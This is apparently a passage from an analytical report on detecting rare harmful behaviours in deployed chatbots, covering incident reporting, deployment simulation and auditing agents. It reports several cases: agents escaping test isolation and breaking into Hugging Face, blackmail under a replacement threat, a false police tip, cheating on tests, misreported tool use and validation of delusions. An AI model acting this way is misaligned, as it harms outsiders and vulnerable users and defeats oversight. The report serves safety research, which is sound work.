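Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in public use process billions a day. They also give each request its own probability of producing the behavior, so the chance of at least one failure becomes

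1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few kinds of request often account for most of the risk. If testers send those requests a tenth as often as the public does, their chance of seeing the behavior in 5,000 conversations drops from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The public will send them without anyone having to anticipate them.

However, these formulas only give the chance that the behavior occurs. Someone also has to notice it and tell the developer. If one in 100 affected people does so, an average of 100 people will have encountered the behavior by the time the first report arrives, however rare it is. Those encounters do little harm if the behavior involves goblins, but the harm can be terrible if a chatbot encourages suicide.

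### What has happened to users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. A psychiatric case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, converts the estimate for psychosis or mania into 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. The same conversion gives the other totals in the table.

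| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so their totals can't be added together. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the users who showed no signs of psychosis or mania, false alarms would come to 0.05 percent of users, most of the 0.07 percent in the table.

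These figures also don't show how ChatGPT affected its users. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

OpenAI published results on how its models replied in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health. The October version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 92 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for the August version. OpenAI also announced, almost three years after ChatGPT's public release, that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

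*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes the chats of 19 participants, who sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4 percent of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9 percent. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The researchers studied people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion, so these percentages don't apply to users in general.

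Researchers in Denmark searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for notes mentioning "chatbot" or "ChatGPT". Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, describes 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by worsening their delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls these cases the tip of the iceberg because the search could only find what staff had written down. For the same reason, dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give a rate of harm. The researchers also stress that they have not shown a causal link.

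It is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused an illness, because a person who is becoming ill may use chatbots more, and the illness may have other causes. In the psychiatric case report, a chatbot confirmed the patient's delusions, but the report's title attributes the psychosis to a substance. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such cases can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do. Another review, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found seven articles on "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

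There is good evidence that chatbots have affirmed people's delusions and sometimes encouraged self-harm, but nobody knows how often this has made someone ill or led to a death.

Several lawsuits allege that chatbots caused their users serious harm. In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. A complaint gives only one side's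 account, and even a full transcript would not show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### Which faults people report

Users are most likely to report a behavior that is visible, strange, easy to share and unwelcome, as Bing's threats were. Programmers won't see a special case hidden in working code if they don't read the code. A plausible wrong answer isn't strange enough to attract attention, and people may not want to post a conversation about suicide, even if the chatbot handled it badly.

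*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database of AI incidents. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The chances of passing each of the six filters multiply. Suppose a dramatic outburst has a 90 percent chance of passing each one, and a subtle error has a 30 percent chance. The outburst will reach the database about 53 percent of the time, and the subtle error about 0.07 percent of the time. A threefold advantage at each filter therefore makes the outburst 729 times as likely to reach the database.

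Some faults, such as the flattery that raised GPT-4o's ratings, go unreported because people like them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a more serious version of this problem in *Who's in Charge?*, which used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed severe potential to distort beliefs. In some conversations, Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED".

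The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. In the main sample, most users who had acted on such beliefs, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators, still expressed the belief and did not express regret.

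Users who sent a message that Claude had written for them and then regretted it rated those conversations well below average. They could see the result, and some told the chatbot that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues could only detect regret within the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who realized the mistake later. Their classifiers also made errors, and other chatbots may behave differently. But the contrast with false beliefs suggests that complaints are a particularly bad way to find them, since the person best placed to report a false belief doesn't think it is false.

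Gradual harm is also easy to miss. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people even though no single message looks unsafe. Because there may be no single reply worth a screenshot, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, probably undercounts dependency and subtle persuasion. It also has no accounts from children themselves, because every report came through someone else, such as a journalist or a regulator.

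### Reports have no denominator

Public reports miss some failures and don't show how many conversations went well. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news stories, is not a complete or representative record of harm. Changes in attention also distort trends. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but the press may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. Østergaard thinks part of the increase in the Danish records came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

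Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading a count can be. They asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when users sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. In a similar OECD database, they rose from eight to 77, but these included duplicates and general stories about the problem. After the researchers removed those, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

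They then estimated the missing denominator from OpenAI's figures, surveys and web traffic:

| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the total number of bad replies rose by two-thirds even though the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Someone who counted only database entries would have concluded that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

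The totals are probably far too high. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's test results on conversations about self-harm to estimate the share of bad replies. OpenAI had selected those conversations for their difficulty and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. If the exaggeration was about the same in both years, it would not affect the trend. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Their uncertainty calculation gives a 58.6 percent chance that use grew while the risk per conversation fell, and a 9.8 percent chance that both grew. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

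### Fixing a fault before anyone understands it

A company that hears about a fault from angry users has to act quickly and may remove the evidence along with the fault. Microsoft limited Bing's conversations and OpenAI withdrew the whole GPT-4o update. Both steps protected users, but neither could show what had caused the behavior.

Leaving a harmful model in public use for an experiment would usually be wrong. But a company can withdraw the model and keep a private copy, along with the conversations that went wrong if its privacy rules allow. It can then reverse each part of the fix separately and see when the behavior returns. Outsiders lose this opportunity when the model is withdrawn, and the company's engineers have less reason to keep investigating once the complaints stop.

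A developer that finds the same fault before release may still be in a hurry to launch, but the fault isn't harming anyone while the developer looks for the cause.

### The comparison with drug safety

Medicine has long had to learn about some harms after a product goes on sale. In December 1961, the medical journal *The Lancet* printed a letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, about thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women were also taking for nausea. McBride wrote that almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe abnormalities, while about 1.5 percent of all babies had abnormalities of any kind. He asked whether other readers had seen the same thing. The British maker had already announced that it was withdrawing thalidomide after reports from abroad, but the drug had already harmed thousands of children worldwide.

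McBride's letter on thalidomide gave the rate of birth defects among exposed babies and the usual rate for comparison, but people who post screenshots of a chatbot have neither figure for the behavior they report.

After thalidomide, several countries set up spontaneous reporting systems, which collect suspected side effects without requiring proof that the drug was responsible. Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964. These systems have no denominator either, because many people take a drug without trouble and many who have trouble never report it. Analysts partly get around this by comparing reports with each other. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

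PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports linking the drug to a particular reaction, b is the number of reports of other reactions to it, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. The method could also work for chatbots. If 40 of 1,000 complaints about one chatbot concerned delusions, compared with 50 of 5,000 about all others, the ratio would be 4 percent divided by 1 percent, or 4.

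A ratio of 4 would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not measure a user's risk or show that the chatbot caused the delusions. News coverage could also produce that ratio, since people who have just read about ChatGPT and delusions may be quicker to report such cases.

Spontaneous reports work best when the harm is otherwise very rare. Thalidomide caused such unusual malformations that a small number of cases stood out. If a drug made heart attacks 20 percent more common, individual doctors would probably not notice, because they see heart attacks anyway. Delusions and suicidal crises also happen fairly often without chatbots, so even an excellent reporting system for chatbots would need support from studies with a comparison group.

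Harmful behavior in AI models is in some ways easier to investigate than harm from drugs. Nobody could ethically give thalidomide to another pregnant woman to check McBride's suspicion, but a developer can send the same conversation to a saved model a thousand times and change one sentence. These tests can show why the model encouraged a delusion, but not whether the encouragement made the user ill, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same user without it.

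Chatbot companies also have information that drug companies lack. They can often examine the conversations and count how many took place, which is how OpenAI could publish its estimates without waiting for complaints. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that companies give independent researchers and health authorities anonymized data on harmful events and on borderline cases, which could reveal early warning signs.

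A drug's chemical formula stays the same from one month to the next, but 50 reports about "ChatGPT" may concern several different models. Combining those reports could hide a fault that existed for only four days.

AI has no broad national reporting system like the ones for drugs. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents as of May 2026, and New York's was not due to take effect until 2027. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and the most powerful general models, but their definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. The two state laws apply to a few leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. None of the three requires the reports to be made public.

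### The case for releasing in stages

Supporters of gradual release can accept these losses and still think the alternatives are worse. If a company kept its models private for years and then released a far more capable one, the public would encounter all the undiscovered faults at once, with no experience of weaker models. Withholding a model also denies people its benefits. The Danish researchers found patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, though Østergaard himself thinks it is too risky to let companies decide whether their products are safe enough.

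There is some evidence that developers learn from release. The estimated fall in bad replies about self-harm is one example, if the trend is real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another, in which limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that its tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and improved its safeguards before restoring access. Because this use was internal, the example supports starting with a small group of users more than learning from public release.

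A small first release can reveal a rare behavior while exposing few users to it. By the earlier calculation, 300,000 conversations have a 95 percent chance of including a behavior that occurs once in 100,000, and only about three users would encounter it. Waiting for 100 million conversations would expose about 1,000 users. But a small release is this effective only if the developer searches the conversations itself. If it relies on user reports and one case in 100 is reported, the chance of getting any report from those 300,000 conversations is only about 3 percent.

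Neither of the best-known cases followed this pattern. Microsoft's preview of Bing reached users around the world within a week, and OpenAI's small-scale test of the flattering GPT-4o update mainly measured whether people liked the replies. A small-scale release is only useful if the developer looks for the right faults and is willing to stop when it finds one.

A release stage also has to last as long as the harm takes to develop. If each person has one conversation a day, 10,000 people produce as many conversations in a day as about 330 people do in a month. The larger group is more likely to reveal a strange reply that depends on an unusual question, but only the smaller group uses the model for long enough to reveal that some users have stopped sleeping or seeing their friends.

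## Can these behaviors be found without relying on the public?

A developer can look for odd behavior without releasing a model to the public. It can search transcripts from training and conversations people had with earlier models, and it has enough computing power to have one model question another. Some of these methods have found problems before launch. But private testing can also harm outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had gained access to other organizations' computer systems.

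### Reading the training transcripts

A developer can keep a record of every task a model attempts during reinforcement learning. A classifier, usually another language model with written instructions on what to look for, reads the records and flags suspicious ones for people to check. Anthropic caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing this way before launch.

The weakness is that somebody has to decide what to flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of an unreleased research model's training. As training went on, agents more often probed the computer systems around their tasks and more often sent messages to other agents when each should have worked alone. OpenAI had the transcripts all along, but it improved its monitors only after these habits had contributed to a break-in at another company, using what it had learned from the break-in.

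Training tasks may also have little in common with how people use a model at home. If a behavior appears only after someone has talked about loneliness for two hours, and no training task resembles that conversation, even a perfect classifier will not find it.

### Summarizing what people do

Real conversations would fill that gap, but there are too many for employees to read, and users expect privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to solve both problems. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The program drops groups that contain too few people, and staff see the remaining groups and their sizes. Anthropic compares the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

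Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find coordinated attempts to abuse Claude and to watch for "unknown unknowns" when Anthropic launched new features. According to *What LLM Users Want*, Clio also showed that many users had found prompts for sexual role-play that got past Anthropic's safety classifier, and that the classifier had flagged some harmless conversations.

These are mostly discoveries about users. Clio can find a fault in the model only if the summaries mention it, and a summary such as "the user asks for feedback on a business plan" doesn't show whether the reply was flattering. Rare faults are also hard to find this way. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times in a million, and if those ten conversations are about different subjects, they will end up in ten different groups. Clio can shorten the time between release and discovery, but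 it can't find anything until people are using the model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has a method for testing unreleased models on real conversations, which it now calls deployment simulation. It introduced an early version, called production evaluations, in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take a conversation that someone had with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After launch, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

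They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the actual rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Among kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts.

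For GPT-5.4, however, deployment simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. Its forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, so assuming no change was a good guess for those. Among the 11 rates that changed more, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, deployment simulation was closer for 8.

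The replayed conversations also don't look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 percent of replayed ones, and at least 98.9 percent of the conventional tests.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the method helped "surface novel forms of misalignment before release", but the paper supports a weaker claim. The only new kind of misbehavior the researchers knew of in these models was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. After launch, they audited replayed conversations and found that such an audit would have revealed the behavior before launch. The behavior was also fairly common, so this result doesn't show how well the method finds rarer ones.

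The worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

This kind of testing has produced a documented warning before a launch, though about familiar faults. *GPT-5.5 The System Card* reports that in testing, GPT-5.5 pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor, but made up tool results less often. OpenAI thought that grading errors might explain the increases and planned to investigate.

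The method can't reliably measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. The method also tests only one reply from the new model, in a conversation where the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If the new model becomes slightly more mystical with every turn, a replay shows only one small step, because the old model kept the conversation sensible up to that point. The researchers tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but the 20 kinds of misbehavior they tested may not depend much on gradual change.

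Coding agents are harder to replay because they run commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the response to each command. When the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of similar commands, a model choosing between a real and a simulated session picked the simulated one as real 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent without these aids.

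Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method with public conversations. The researchers tested this by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data.

### Models that question other models

Auditing agents don't need any user data. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then plays the user for many turns and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses. A "judge" model scores the transcript. The researcher's part can take only minutes.

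In its first published trial, *Petri* used 111 such instructions on 14 leading models and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used it in the safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Tests in invented situations have caught at least one well-known behavior before launch. In 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it was about to be replaced, and the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair, according to The Jerusalem Post. No user had reported anything like it. The test showed that the model could make such a threat, but the scenario put unusual pressure on it, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

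Auditing agents can vary the details of a situation endlessly, but they explore only the situations somebody thinks to describe. Models may also recognize that a situation is invented. According to a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of another set of simulated scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often written that it was in a test. That set consisted of many variants of only three stories.

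### Small releases and reports from outsiders

A small opt-in release, such as the alpha tests OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update, works best when the developer tells the first users what to watch for. Anthropic automatically monitored Claude Mythos Preview before giving selected organizations early access in 2026. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the findings, reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000. Anthropic urged the organizations not to run the model unmonitored.

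A small release can fail, as Microsoft's did in India. Deepa Gupta reported Sydney's hostility on the company's own forum, but Microsoft needed a way to get her report to someone who understood it.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, introduce a proposal by 34 authors for building such a system. The full paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), recommends three changes:

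- Outsiders would use a standard report form, with agreed rules about what testing is acceptable. The form would make it easier for a developer to reproduce the fault and decide how urgent it is.
- Developers would run disclosure programs modeled on bug bounties, in which software companies pay people for reporting security holes. The programs would cover many kinds of flaw, and would include a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
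- A shared system would pass reports to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

The safe harbor matters because investigating a harmful behavior often means provoking it, which can look like abuse and may violate the terms of use. A researcher who risks a lawsuit or a closed account has good reason not to report the behavior.

Someone can file a flaw report before anyone is hurt and explain in it how to reproduce the problem, whereas an incident database records harm that somebody says has already happened.

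HackerOne, a company that works with outside security researchers, backed the proposal in Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. But the few laws on AI incidents in force by 2026 require developers to report them and don't create a channel for someone like Gupta. In the summer of 2026, METR was still urging companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That suggests the industry still had no common procedure even for problems it found itself.

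### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

METR made this appeal after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was running a private test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than released ones, and each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access. Instead, agents found ways to leave messages for each other and reach the internet.

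Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The behavior resembles the cheating on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but their reasoning shows they thought the scoring program would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

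OpenAI's timeline shows how long it took to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the board and reaching the internet |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | With the affected system rebuilt, testing resumes and the agents set up a new board |
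| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on July 17, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

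Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, and received more than a thousand transcripts that included the models' reasoning. That was much better evidence than outsiders had about Bing or the GPT-4o update. But they looked mostly at one week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

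The investigators also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. This meant they couldn't repeat the test with solvable tasks, or without the message board, to see which condition mattered. There was too much text to read unaided, so they relied heavily on OpenAI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, a reader pointed to a footnote in which one of these models had described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Others objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation can edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

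### Anthropic's incidents and the false tip

On July 30, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

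The search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, about seven months after the incident happened in January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

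An outside evaluator, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found another case. It reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, were milder. Claude submitted a form it shouldn't have, exploited a basic software flaw, and worked around limits on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

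Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. One of the pages had a form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip on July 18 saying that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

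The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). They could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, because a false tip from a model looks like one from a person, and only Anthropic had the record connecting the tip to its model. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behavior.

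### Did internal discovery work?

In all these cases, the developer or evaluator could give a good explanation of what had happened because it had complete records, could identify which model had acted, and could usually read the model's reasoning. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was never released to the public.

The companies' own checks failed to protect people outside. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and a supposedly thorough search overlooked one of Anthropic's incidents. A team at OpenAI saw the warning signs about six weeks before the attack, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't learn what the signs meant. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, but that time the decision-makers did hear employees' worries about GPT-4o's flattery and launched it anyway.

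Both companies have since tried to shorten the delay. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's new system should alert staff within 30 minutes and pause the work if nobody resolves the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures could have limited the damage in July, but they target the kind of behavior that had just caused trouble.

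Public use would probably not have revealed this behavior either. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems could drop more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and software. Private tests can produce behavior that ordinary users would almost never see, so they are useful for discovery but also need their own safeguards.

### Which earlier cases would these methods have caught?

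Most of these methods didn't exist at the time of the earlier cases, so the table's entries are judgments, except where the report has already described what happened.

| Method | Bing's hostility | GPT-4o's flattery | Cheating on tests | Goblins | Spiral personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts | Unlikely | Possibly | Caught it | Probably | Unlikely |
| Usage analysis | After release | During the A/B test | Possibly | Unlikely | After release |
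| Replayed conversations | Possibly | Probably | Possibly | Probably | Unlikely |
| Auditing agents | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unlikely | Probably |
| Small release | A user complained | Users liked it | Testers missed it | Staff noticed in GPT-5.5 | Unlikely |
| Reports from outsiders | Probably | Too late | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Replaying conversations could have revealed the rise in "goblin" even if nobody had thought to search for the word. Suppose "goblin" appeared in 20 of every 100,000 replies before GPT-5.1 and then rose by 175 percent, to 55. In 300,000 replayed conversations, the count would go from 60 to 165, a difference of about seven standard errors. A program could compare 50,000 words this way, apply the Bonferroni correction, and still flag "goblin". It would also flag many harmless changes, so a person would have to recognize that "goblin" was the odd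 one.

Auditing agents are the method best suited to Bing and the spiral personas, because both developed over many turns. Lu and colleagues made models drift by using simulated users who were upset or curious about the model's nature, and Paech's Spiral-Bench does much the same for delusions. To catch Bing's behavior this way, though, Microsoft would have had to test the whole product, including its instructions and search results, and someone would have had to think of simulating a user who wants to talk about feelings with a search engine. Replays would work less well for spiral personas, because each one tests only the next small step.

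GPT-4o's flattery would have been the easiest to measure, because it was common. Suppose the old version flattered people in 30 percent of requests for advice and the update did so in 40 percent. Replaying 2,000 such requests with each version would show a difference of more than six standard errors. The employees who found the update too eager to please could then have cited this measurement against the favorable A/B test.
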